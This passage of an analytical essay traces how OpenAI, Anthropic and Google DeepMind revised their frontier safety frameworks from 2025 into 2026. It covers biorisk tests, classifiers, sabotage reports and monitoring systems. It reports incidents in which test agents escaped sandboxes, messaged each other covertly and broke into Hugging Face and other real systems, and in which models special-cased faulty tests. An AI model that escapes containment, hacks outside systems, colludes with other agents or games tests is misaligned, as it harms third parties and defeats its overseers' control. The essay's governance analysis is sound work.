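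Mowshowitz pointed out that the threshold for autonomy had risen. Previously, a model was "Critical" if it could survive and replicate in the outside world with little instruction, steal its own weights, or do AI research without help. To be Critical for self-improvement, a model now had to be a superhuman research scientist or speed up progress fivefold for several months. At that speed, he calculated, OpenAI would have trained at least three more generations of models before it could confirm that the first had reached the threshold. OpenAI intended the fivefold measure as a backstop and the superhuman researcher as the earlier warning, but he considered the latter threshold extremely high too.

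Mowshowitz was equally puzzled by OpenAI's plan for a model that undermines its safeguards. OpenAI would strengthen the safeguards until they worked, but he thought a company that found such behaviour in a dangerous model should not consider releasing it.

OpenAI defended the change in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It described the tracked categories as areas where it had "mature evaluations and ongoing safeguards", and the research categories as a way to prepare for what came next. Sorting risks this way is reasonable for a testing programme, because a rule that depends on an unreliable test can delay harmless models and miss dangerous ones. But it is a somewhat circular way to decide which dangers matter, since an area gets strict rules partly because it already has tests and safeguards. The explanation does not suggest that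 OpenAI thought misaligned AI was improbable.

### Anthropic activates its third safety level

Anthropic's policy required it to treat a model as having crossed a threshold unless it could show that the model was clearly below it. Anthropic first did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under its ASL-3 protections. In the *TIME* article *New Claude Model Triggers Stricter Safeguards at Anthropic*, Perrigo called this the policy's first real test.

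The threshold in doubt was the one for helping amateurs with CBRN weapons. Anthropic had concentrated on biology, for reasons it gave in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025). A virus can spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits had removed some of the practical obstacles to an attack. The company described a biological attack as unlikely but potentially very damaging, and acknowledged that its staff disagreed about the size of the risk.

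To measure uplift, Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans.

| Group | Average score | Relative to the internet-only group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1.00 |
| With Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
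| With Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while a ratio of 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4 was below the lower threshold, and every participant's plan contained critical failures. But Anthropic considered the result too close to rule out ASL-3, which was sensible with groups this small. If the internet-only group had averaged 22% instead of 25%, the ratio would have been about 2.9, above the lower threshold.

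A ratio of 5 was also impossible to reach, because the internet-only group scored 25% and even perfect plans would have scored only four times as high. A ratio depends heavily on what people can do without the model, though Anthropic also had an alternative measure based on raw uplift.

The other evidence was mixed. On one long virology task, Opus 4 scored 0.83, just above the 0.80 that Anthropic treated as a sign that a model had reached ASL-3. It did better than experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than the previous model and well short of the 27 that would have caused concern. Outside experts who questioned it for three days found that it substantially increased the risk at some stages of acquiring a weapon, but it also made errors that would have stopped many attackers.

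Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, also questioned whether such tests measure the danger of amateurs developing weapons. Anthropic, too, said it was unsure how uplift on its tests would carry over to the real world. In 2024 it had run a laboratory trial with eight participants, some of whom could use Claude while the rest had only the internet. Claude gave no detectable advantage, but both groups did surprisingly well. The trial was far too small to settle whether Claude helps, though it gave some reason to doubt that a lack of practical skill would stop most amateurs.

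Anthropic applied the protections to Opus 4 because it could no longer show that the model was below the threshold. It had not determined before the release that the model had crossed it, and it reserved the right to remove the protections if later tests were reassuring. The threshold had no exact boundary, but Anthropic could still make a decision because its policy specified what to do in case of doubt.

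### What the protections did

Anthropic had begun to prepare these protections before it knew whether Opus 4 would need them. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes how they were meant to stop "universal jailbreaks", which are prompting methods that reliably get around a model's safeguards. An attacker trying to make a weapon needs help with many difficult steps over a long period, so a single leaked answer matters much less than a method that works every time. For this reason, Anthropic did not aim to block isolated facts such as the chemical formula of sarin.

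Its main defence was a set of classifiers, separate language models that scan users' messages and Claude's replies in real time. Anthropic wrote descriptions of prohibited, borderline and clearly acceptable uses, generated artificial conversations of each kind, and trained the classifiers on them. At first the classifiers covered only biological weapons. Slower monitors checked conversations afterwards for anything the classifiers missed.

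Anthropic also paid outsiders to report universal jailbreaks. When it learned of one, it could use a language model to write many variations, then train a classifier to recognise them. It aimed to do this within days or weeks. Vetted organisations with a legitimate need could get exemptions from some of the blocking.

Anthropic protected the weights with more than a hundred security controls. For example, two people had to authorise access, and limits on outgoing data made it harder to copy such large files unnoticed. The controls were meant mainly to stop sophisticated criminals and other attackers without government backing. On 14 May, shortly before the release, Anthropic had narrowed the standard so that it no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders.

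All the deployment measures targeted people who might misuse the model. Better security could also make it harder for a misaligned model to copy its own weights out of the company, but Anthropic had designed and justified it as protection against thieves.

### The affirmative case on misalignment

Opus 4's release tested only the misuse half of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic had revised the other half in March 2025, when version 2.1 split the threshold for automated AI research into two levels. A model reaches the lower level, AI R&D-4, if it can replace an entry-level researcher, and AI R&D-5 if it can dramatically accelerate AI progress.

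At AI R&D-4, Anthropic required the ASL-3 security standard and an "affirmative case" about misalignment. The company would show that it had reduced the most immediate risks to acceptable levels, drawing on evidence about the model's abilities and alignment, on monitoring and other safeguards, and on its overall reasoning. It also expected to require an affirmative case at AI R&D-5, along with at least ASL-4 security.

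The requirement was more definite than in October 2024, when Anthropic had only expected to ask for such a case. It was also stronger than OpenAI's rule for self-improvement, which at "High" required only security measures. But Anthropic still did not say how much risk was acceptable or give an example of sufficient evidence. The CBRN threshold had led to working classifiers, monitors and access rules, but nobody had yet had to write the document required at AI R&D-4.

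This difference became more important once the ASL-3 protections were in place. A later model that reached AI R&D-4 would need the same security that Opus 4 already had, so the main new requirement would be the affirmative case. That was the least developed part of the company's policy, and the company would have to make it work when its models could replace some of its own researchers.

Anthropic had evidence that its models sometimes behaved in ways their users did not intend, though in much milder forms. It found that Opus 4, when given programming tasks with faulty tests, sometimes added a special case to the program to make it pass. In one example, the program checked which test was running and produced the error message that test expected. Opus 4 did this much less often than its predecessor, Claude Sonnet 3.7. In one comparison, it reported the faulty test instead when the user had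 explicitly asked for an honest solution. These small failures would not justify holding back a model. But no amount of such behaviour would have triggered the affirmative case, because Anthropic had tied it to the ability to automate research.

In version 2.1, Anthropic also withdrew its 2023 promise to define each safety level before training models at the level below. Hubinger had relied on that promise when he defended the unfinished policy. Anthropic now said that dangerous abilities don't arrive in neat levels, and that it would instead reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it moved to stronger safeguards. This probably reflects how AI develops more accurately, but it is a weaker commitment, since a company can reconsider a list without filling the gaps in it. The gaps extended beyond misalignment, as Anthropic had added a threshold for models that could substantially help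 a state's weapons programme without yet specifying the ASL-4 protections this would require.

### Google DeepMind's two revisions

Google DeepMind had gone further than either company in naming misalignment as a separate risk. In February 2025, it acknowledged that its first framework had focused primarily on misuse and added a section on "deceptive alignment", the danger that an AI system deliberately undermines human control (Google DeepMind, 2025). It took no position on how likely this was. It also removed the separate autonomy category, which it had explained in 2024 mainly as a kind of misuse, and said the new section covered most of the advanced risk.

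The section has two levels, both based on "instrumental reasoning", which roughly means working out how to reach a goal. For the first level, where a model's awareness and stealth start to threaten human control, Google DeepMind proposed using an automated monitor in high-stakes settings to check the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. A model reaches the second level when such monitoring is no longer enough, and for that level the company proposed only continued research.

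The first level is useful because it links a recognisable ability to a protection that engineers can build. But the obligation was weak, because the company wrote only that it "may" apply automated monitoring and described its protocols as recommendations for the whole industry, which it might not follow unless others did. For misuse thresholds, by contrast, a governing body had to approve a safety case (a structured argument that the risk was low enough) before general release.

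Google DeepMind, though, recommended stricter security for AI research capabilities than for weapons capabilities. For a model that could help a poorly equipped attacker cause mass casualties, it recommended only the second of RAND's security levels, because such an attacker was unlikely to be able to steal it. For models that could accelerate or automate AI research, it recommended the third and fourth levels, because a thief could use one to build something more dangerous.

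A second revision followed in September. The trade publication iTnews' *Google's revised AI safety framework adds manipulation protection* reported that the company had expanded its approach to misalignment beyond exploratory measures. The framework itself still labelled the section "exploratory" and described its levels as illustrations. The more important change was to AI research, which Google DeepMind took out of the misuse section and made a category of its own. The requirements before using a model now differed as follows:

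| Threshold reached | Before external release | Before large-scale internal use |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation | Safety case | Not required |
| AI research | Safety case | Safety case |
| Instrumental reasoning | No explicit standard | No explicit standard |

For AI research, the company could consider a model's propensities as well as the strength of the safeguards. It also described its protections as a way to counter the "misaligned expression" of dangerous abilities. A model that could greatly accelerate research might therefore have its behaviour checked before thousands of employees used it, even though the misalignment section did not require this.

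Google DeepMind and Anthropic both tied their firmest requirements about misaligned models to the ability to automate research. OpenAI tied its own to hacking ability and set no such requirement for automated research at the "High" level. This choice affects when the protections begin, because a model might become a capable hacker well before or after it can replace a researcher. None of the three companies required a safeguard on evidence of misaligned behaviour alone.

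The September revision also added a threshold for harmful manipulation, covering models that people could misuse to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behaviours" in high-stakes situations, on a scale that could lead to severe harm. A model that reached it would need a safety case before external release, as would one that could help with a weapon. OpenAI had removed persuasion from its framework five months earlier because the risk did not fit its criteria. Google DeepMind said it was building on its earlier research into identifying and evaluating how AI manipulates people.

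## January to June 2026: thresholds for misaligned AI enter the frameworks

Since March 2025, Anthropic's policy had included a requirement to write an affirmative case on misalignment, but no model had triggered it by the end of the year. The company had practised with *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), which assessed the models it was using that summer. One of the report's two internal reviewers was Evan Hubinger, who in 2023 had wanted every policy to reserve a place for alignment tests until researchers could develop them.

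Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic wrote that the policy had so far come into force mainly over human misuse, and the critics say much the same about emphasis. Over the next six months, Anthropic and Google each set a separate threshold for misaligned AI, and OpenAI covered the subject in a document written for regulators.

### The sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher, so the model did not need an affirmative case. Anthropic still wrote its February 2026 report on the model. When it launched the previous model, Opus 4.5, it had promised that its sabotage reports on more capable models would meet the standard of an affirmative case even if one was not required, because it found the assessments behind such judgements more subjective than it wanted. If its judgement about the threshold was wrong, the analysis would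 already exist.

Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* defines sabotage as a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with that organisation's systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. For example, a model might falsify the results of safety research. The report excludes cases where a person's harmful intentions are central, so it covers misalignment rather than misuse.

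Most of the argument is about whether Opus 4.6 has hidden goals that it pursues consistently. Anthropic gave three reasons to think it does not:

- Earlier models trained in much the same way had shown no warning signs in very wide use. Researchers who deliberately tried to train misaligned models had also found it hard to make them consistent or subtle.
- Anthropic's tests of the model's alignment found no evidence of such goals.
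- The model was very unlikely to be capable of hiding such goals from those tests.

Anthropic thought none of these was enough by itself. It added that Opus 4.6 was poor at long, complicated plans and at reasoning without writing it out, so even a misaligned version would struggle to evade the company's monitoring.

Some of this evidence came from other Claude models. To check whether training rewarded the pursuit of power, Anthropic had Opus 4.5 score each training environment from 0 to 100, and no score was above 18. This is weak evidence if Opus 4.5 is unreliable. Anthropic trusted models as evaluators mainly because of dozens of hours of human checks.

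The report then goes through eight ways in which sabotage could lead to disaster. Four of them show how much the argument depends on the model's motives:

| Route to disaster | What the model would have to do | Reassurance from its apparent motives | Reassurance from monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing safety research badly on purpose | Many simple acts | Strong | Weak |
| Planting hidden flaws in code for later models to use | A few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
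| Copying itself to an outside server and running there | A few complex acts | Moderate | Moderate |
| Running inside Anthropic without permission | Several complex acts | Moderate | Weak |

Deliberately bad research is hard to catch because each failure looks like an ordinary mistake. Anthropic thought such sabotage was unlikely to make any one experiment or safeguard take more than four times as long, because people still took part in all the critical work. It expected this protection to weaken as it automated more research. Its monitors also missed some internal uses of the model, and it had not tested the automatic monitors from end to end.

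Anthropic concluded that the risk was "very low but not negligible". It also listed events that would put this conclusion in doubt. One is a new model that does much of its reasoning outside readable text. Another is a broad deployment in which fewer than 25 technical staff could see what the model was doing, if one of the eight routes clearly applied. The list is more specific than anything in the 2025 policy about what an affirmative case should contain.

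METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted copy and agreed with the overall rating, but found several supporting claims weak without more analysis and experiments. It worried most that Opus 4.6 might have behaved well in the alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. It also reported some minor misaligned behaviour that those tests had missed.

METR added that it was more confident because the model had already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. That record is reasonable evidence about Opus 4.6, but nobody had it when Anthropic decided to release the model. A later model with more opportunity to do damage might do serious harm within its first few weeks of use. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that in August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very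 low to low.

### Four thresholds in Anthropic's third policy

Two weeks after publishing the sabotage report, Anthropic replaced the policy that had set its standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February, and four revisions followed by July. Its centre is a table that separates what the company itself will do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the table comes to roughly this:

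| Threshold | What Anthropic plans to do | What every leading developer should be able to argue |
|---|---|---|
| A model significantly helps people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | Keep its ASL-3 protections, or better ones | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| A model replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons | Extend protections at least as strong to more uses, and share the most worrying threats with policymakers | The same holds even for well-resourced attackers |
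| Misaligned AI in high-stakes settings | Describe its models' abilities, tendencies and monitoring, and the overall risk, in regular reports | AI systems will not commit sabotage that irreversibly and substantially raises the odds of a global catastrophe |
| A model automates or dramatically accelerates the work of top research teams | Pursue published goals for security, record-keeping, alignment tests and attacks on its own safeguards | No user, employee or AI system acting alone is likely to cause a catastrophe |

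Cyber misuse has no row, and the policy has dropped radiological and nuclear weapons. By a simple count, Anthropic no longer centres its policy on misuse, because two rows concern weapons and the other two call for an argument about misaligned models.

The misalignment row is unusual because it depends on how people use a model as well as on what the model can do. An AI system crosses the threshold if people rely on it heavily and give it extensive access to sensitive assets, and if it has a moderate capacity for independent action and deception. It must also be plausible that the system could carry out catastrophic sabotage if directed towards it, on purpose or by accident. The same model might cross the threshold inside Anthropic, where it helps train its successor, but not in an office where it drafts letters.

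The row applies even if nobody has shown that a model is misaligned. This partly avoids the difficulty Hubinger described in 2023, that a deceptive model can pass tests of its intentions. But the difficulty returns when the developer has to show that the risk is low. While the danger is only plausible, the developer can rely mainly on evidence of what its models cannot do. Later it will probably need some combination of restrictions and code review, tests showing that the models can't commit sabotage unnoticed, monitoring of internal use, and evidence that the models are not inclined to deceive people.

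Ideally, Anthropic wants outside bodies with authority over all leading developers to decide whether such an argument is good enough. Until those bodies exist, it suggests that auditors or standards organisations could make that judgement voluntarily.

Between February and July, Anthropic renamed the row from "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" to a name that referred to misaligned AI directly, but kept the same definition. The threshold for new weapons became much more precise over the same months. At first it covered significant help to groups such as "moderately resourced expert-backed teams". By July, the test was whether a well-funded team could use the model in place of one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. Anthropic was therefore still refining its misuse thresholds faster than its new misalignment threshold, though it also changed the threshold for automated research.

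### What each row obliges Anthropic to do

The firmest of Anthropic's own promises, in the first row, is to keep its classifiers at least as robust as the original ones. The ASL-3 protections already exist. But even this promise offers protection only where the company applies the classifiers. According to The Next Web, the blocking classifiers did not run on traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms until April 2026.

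For misaligned AI, Anthropic commits firmly only to describing the risk. It expects to meet the standard it recommends to others, but does not guarantee this, because its models may become better at detecting and manipulating tests. It makes a similar reservation about weapons, where attackers keep adapting, but there somebody can check whether a classifier is running.

That duty has some advantages over the affirmative case it replaced. Anthropic has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, whether or not a model has crossed a threshold. The reports cover some models that only Anthropic's staff use, including any that do large-scale research without supervision. The affirmative case would have come later, but in it Anthropic would have had to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. In a Risk Report, Anthropic can conclude that the risk is high and explain why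 it is going ahead anyway.

If that explanation relies heavily on the risks that competitors are creating anyway, it must be approved by Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that chooses some of the directors. Since April, the trust has also been able to demand an outside review. Unless it does, a review is compulsory only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report omits so much that readers could not judge its conclusions.

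METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* examined Anthropic's argument in February that the risk of a catastrophe from models automating research was very low. METR did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. An outside review like this puts pressure on Anthropic but cannot stop a model, because the policy lets the company's executives rely on their own assessment.

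The automated research threshold therefore matters a great deal, and Anthropic has had trouble defining it. Version 3.0 dropped the lower of the two 2025 levels, at which a model could replace a junior researcher, and kept the higher one, at which a model could fit two years of AI progress into one. Readers pointed out that this might mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would not necessarily double the speed of progress. In April, Anthropic explained that it meant progress in what AI systems can do overall.

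By July a model would cross the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It would also cross if the company observed or expected AI progress at twice the normal rate, with automated research as a plausible major cause.

This leaves a large gap. Suppose AI greatly speeds up research, but new ideas become harder to find, so the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic would not consider the second test met, because it wants the test to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. Yet a company in that position would rely heavily on AIs to do its research, and those AIs could sabotage the work. The misalignment row should still cover them, but its requirements are weaker.

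### The dropped commitment to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) opened with a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards, which implied that the company would stop if its safeguards fell behind. Version 3.0 added the row that gives misaligned AI its own threshold, but it also removed this commitment, and all the thresholds lost much of their force as a result.

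If a model crosses the automated research threshold, Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor that has one, or soon will, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either applies. In April it clarified that it remained free to pause in other circumstances. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that it paused the general release of new advanced models in November.

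Anthropic's main reason for the change was competition. It argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker protections, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic also explained what had gone wrong with its original plan. It had hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade governments and other companies to act. In biology, its models began to pass most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. A large laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and by the time such studies finished, more powerful models were available. Meanwhile, governments had shifted their focus to competitiveness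 and growth.

The last reason was that a single company might be unable to meet the higher requirements. RAND had concluded that nobody could yet achieve its top security level, which is meant to stop the most capable state attackers. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels to be easy to reach, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

None of these reasons is a doubt about whether AI will be misaligned. Anthropic's example of an inconclusive threshold came from biology, which critics of the frameworks usually treat as the well-measured risk. Its example of a requirement it could not meet alone concerned theft of the model weights. A policy that covered only misuse would have had both problems.

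Williams and Freund, two researchers at the AI governance research organisation GovAI, gave the fullest independent assessment in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Their first reaction was rather negative, but they became more positive. They were most worried that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, because this made the company more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They also thought a pause would be a believable warning and would attract much more attention than a report of high risk.

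They were less worried than some other critics because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and because a footnote in the old policy let the company relax its safeguards if competitors did not have equivalent ones. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since admitting it could do the company enormous harm. The judgement that Opus 4.6 could not replace a junior researcher is the kind that such pressure might distort, although crossing that threshold would have required a written case, not automatically a pause.

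On balance, Williams and Freund thought it better for Anthropic to be honest about its constraints than to retain a promise it would not keep. They valued the new reports, particularly those on models used internally, and noted that Anthropic had not lowered any safeguards already in place. But they thought it could have made more commitments on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before deploying models above a certain level of capability. They also feared that other companies would copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

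Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* is harsher, describing the policy as a plan of action that has no real commitments and depends on the reader trusting the company. Anthropic similarly calls its safety goals public targets, not hard commitments, though it does report on them. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that in October it completed a system for finding ways around its classifiers, almost three months early. But that goal concerned chemical and biological weapons. The goals for misaligned AI include systematic alignment assessments that use evidence from inside the model, and it is much harder to say when such an assessment is good enough.

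### Google's lower tier for stealthy models

Google's framework also became more specific about misalignment in April. The September 2025 version described two levels of "instrumental reasoning" but set no explicit standard for accepting the risk. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) puts misalignment and AI research in one category and sets out a procedure for both.

The new version adds "tracked capability levels" below the critical ones. A critical level marks a risk of severe harm, while a tracked level marks harm that is significant but not severe. Google set one tracked level for CBRN weapons and one for "stealth and situational awareness". The second closely follows the first misalignment level from 2025, for a model that might significantly undermine human control, but reaching it now has consequences:

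| Level reached | Before external release | Before high-risk internal use |
|---|---|---|
| CBRN, tracked | Assessment of the remaining risk | Not required |
| CBRN, cyberattacks or manipulation, critical | The same, with a safety case | Not required |
| Stealth and situational awareness, tracked | Assessment of the remaining risk | Assessment of the remaining risk |
| AI research, critical | The same, with a safety case | The same, with a safety case |

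High-risk internal use means work such as building Google's security systems or automating AI research. Google is stricter about misalignment than about misuse here, because a misaligned model is already inside the company, while a terrorist would first have to get access to a model. In 2025 Google said only that it might add safeguards such as monitoring the model's written reasoning, but it now says it will if it finds the risk unacceptable.

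The standard is still loose. Google can accept the risk if it judges that a model is very unlikely to have harmful tendencies, and it has not said what evidence would support that judgement. It can also keep developing a model that has reached the level, because the assessment applies only to certain uses.

Google's ranking of the dangers is also odd. It classes the risk from a model that might significantly undermine human control as less than severe, but treats misalignment as potentially severe once a model can greatly accelerate or automate AI research. Version 3.1 also drops the higher misalignment level from 2025, so a model that became extremely stealthy without becoming a strong AI researcher would not need a safety case because of its stealth.

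### Loss of control becomes a legal category

Anthropic and Google chose their own thresholds, but by 2026 the law also required large developers to consider misaligned models. The European Union's Code of Practice, which explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, lists loss of control as a risk alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control broadly, as people losing the ability to direct, modify or shut down a model. California's SB 53 describes more concrete events, including a model evading the control of its developer or user, and a model doing something without meaningful human oversight that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

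OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet these requirements, combines the two approaches. Its definition of loss of control covers models that people can't reliably direct, modify or shut down, as well as autonomous conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it. None of the three categories that OpenAI tracked under its Preparedness Framework was equivalent. The new framework also covers harmful manipulation, a year after OpenAI removed persuasion from the Preparedness Framework.

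The legal document also sets a lower threshold for harm. It covers risks that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident, while the Preparedness Framework's threshold is thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

OpenAI divides loss of control into three tiers. At the first, a model can deceive people only in narrow situations and with a lot of prompting. At the second, it can do long, complex tasks about as well as a human expert and reliably avoid detection, for example by hiding software flaws that an expert reviewer would miss. At the third, it outperforms the best experts at most complex projects, and monitoring can no longer rule out that it is evading human control.

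On paper, the loss-of-control tiers matter as much as the weapons tiers. OpenAI will not deploy a model if the remaining risk in any category is above an acceptable level, and in some cases it applies the same process to internal models that might get around oversight. But it calls the loss-of-control tiers exploratory, except where they concern self-improvement, while it describes its cyber tiers as measurable thresholds for making decisions. Legally requiring OpenAI to cover loss of control does not give it a reliable way to measure that risk.

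OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. At the end of June, OpenAI had a published tier for models that can evade monitoring, while its main framework still treated such behaviour as a subject for research. Anthropic likewise deals with its legal duties in a separate compliance document.

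## July to December 2026: agents breach real systems and a cyber threshold brings alignment requirements

On 11 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers without being told to. Hugging Face reported the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI traced it to its own agents on 20 July and disclosed its part in the breach the next day.

### The test that reached Hugging Face

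The agents were attempting ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which a model must break into a piece of software to find a hidden answer. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had wanted to test the limits of its models' abilities, so it ran versions that refused fewer hacking requests and left off the classifiers that block such requests in its products. It relied on an isolated test environment to contain the agents, but they escaped, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and took some from Hugging Face's production database.

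One of the models involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released to the public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to an unreleased research model of similar size, and explains why OpenAI thinks the agents behaved as they did. Of the tasks the agents discussed with one another, 93% were among the 198 that OpenAI's models had never solved. The agents rarely gave up, even when a task looked impossible, and training may have reinforced some earlier cheating. Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart had also found a way to leave one another messages, so they could share discoveries and divide the work.

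Most of the agents already had the answer. But they had read online that the test also checked how a model found its answer, and they kept hacking to satisfy that check. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the intrusion did not raise their scores.

This was misalignment, since nobody at OpenAI intended it, but the agents were trying to pass a test, a much narrower aim than the one in the classic argument. Still, some of them stopped reasoning about their own tasks and began to collect credentials and access that might be useful to the group. That looks a little like instrumental convergence, the power-seeking step in that argument.

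Some of the agents refused to take part, and one wrote in its reasoning that what the others were doing was "clearly unethical". Another hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until a second agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, which the hesitant agent took as permission. A test of one agent working alone could easily miss this kind of influence between agents.

OpenAI had some warning, as an internal team saw an agent using the message board in late May and also found cases of forbidden internet access. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July did not know about the board or understand what the communication meant, and the hacking tests resumed.

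Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* describes another case, which OpenAI had disclosed the day before. An unreleased model, known for its mathematics, ignored an instruction to keep its test results private and posted them on a public website. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compared accidents with internal models to a new aeroplane that crashes during a test flight onto people who weren't passengers. Rules about when to release a model do little to protect people from such accidents.

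### Three breaches by Claude models

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that in six of these runs, Claude models had gained access to the real systems of three organisations, with the earliest cases in April. The six runs were meant to be exercises against invented companies. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. Anthropic had managed to reach two of the organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

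Three different models were involved, and they reacted differently to signs that their targets were real:

| Model | What it did | How it reacted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Broke into a real company that shared a name with the invented one, and reached several hundred rows of its data | Recognised in all four runs that the system was real, and carried on |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package, which 15 real systems ran | Noted that this would be wrong on the real internet, then reasoned its way back to believing in a simulation |
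| An unreleased research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Concluded that the target was real, and stopped |

Anthropic considered these incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It saw no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and thought the models had mostly done what the exercise asked while mistaken about where they were. That description fits the research model, but it fits Opus 4.7 less well, because Opus 4.7 continued after recognising that the system was real. In two runs, it did so after deciding that the real company must be part of the exercise. Anthropic was somewhat encouraged that the newest model had stopped, but warned that three isolated incidents were not a controlled comparison.

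According to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026), Anthropic responded by temporarily halting training, tightening security and making organisational changes.

Other organisations had seen similar behaviour. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported that Meta's models had also escaped from test environments. The UK's AI Security Institute had documented 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during hacking tests. For example, models tried to set up false identities online and to slip harmful code into software that volunteers develop in public. Mythos 5 accounted for most of this behaviour, while GPT-5.6 Sol was involved in two of the 19 actions.

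### OpenAI slows down

On 7 August OpenAI announced that Astra, a model still in development, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability. Astra had played no part in the breach. OpenAI had rated earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at "High", according to its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). The company stopped internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all of the model's work as an agent for risky or misaligned actions, including during training and testing.

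Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time OpenAI had paused any part of AI development over safety concerns.

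OpenAI also acknowledged a gap in its monitoring. It had focused on the models its staff were using and on its leading training runs, because it considered these the most dangerous. It had not covered every run in which a model could use tools, and the monitors were not running on the July tests. Constantin, reporting the announcement, stressed that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped.

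In the new monitoring system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to slower and more expensive AI investigators, which examine the model's reasoning and actions. If the investigators find a likely violation of an important security boundary, the system alerts staff, who are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI estimated that monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

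OpenAI later replayed the July activity through its expanded system. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reported that the system raised an alert about half an hour after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. That would have left time to intervene, but OpenAI had used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitors, so the replay was an easier test than a new kind of misbehaviour would be.

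OpenAI wanted an approach that "extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework". Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was rewriting the framework because models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds, most of which dated from 2023.

### Astra reaches the Critical threshold

On 1 September OpenAI confirmed that Astra was its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches that level if it can, without human help, produce "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many well-protected critical systems. A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. A model also reaches that level if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened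 browser and a hardened operating system and turned them into working attacks.

OpenAI decided that it had to guard against two routes to serious harm. Malicious users might direct Astra to attack a system, or Astra might attack one without permission. The safeguards and test results for each were as follows:

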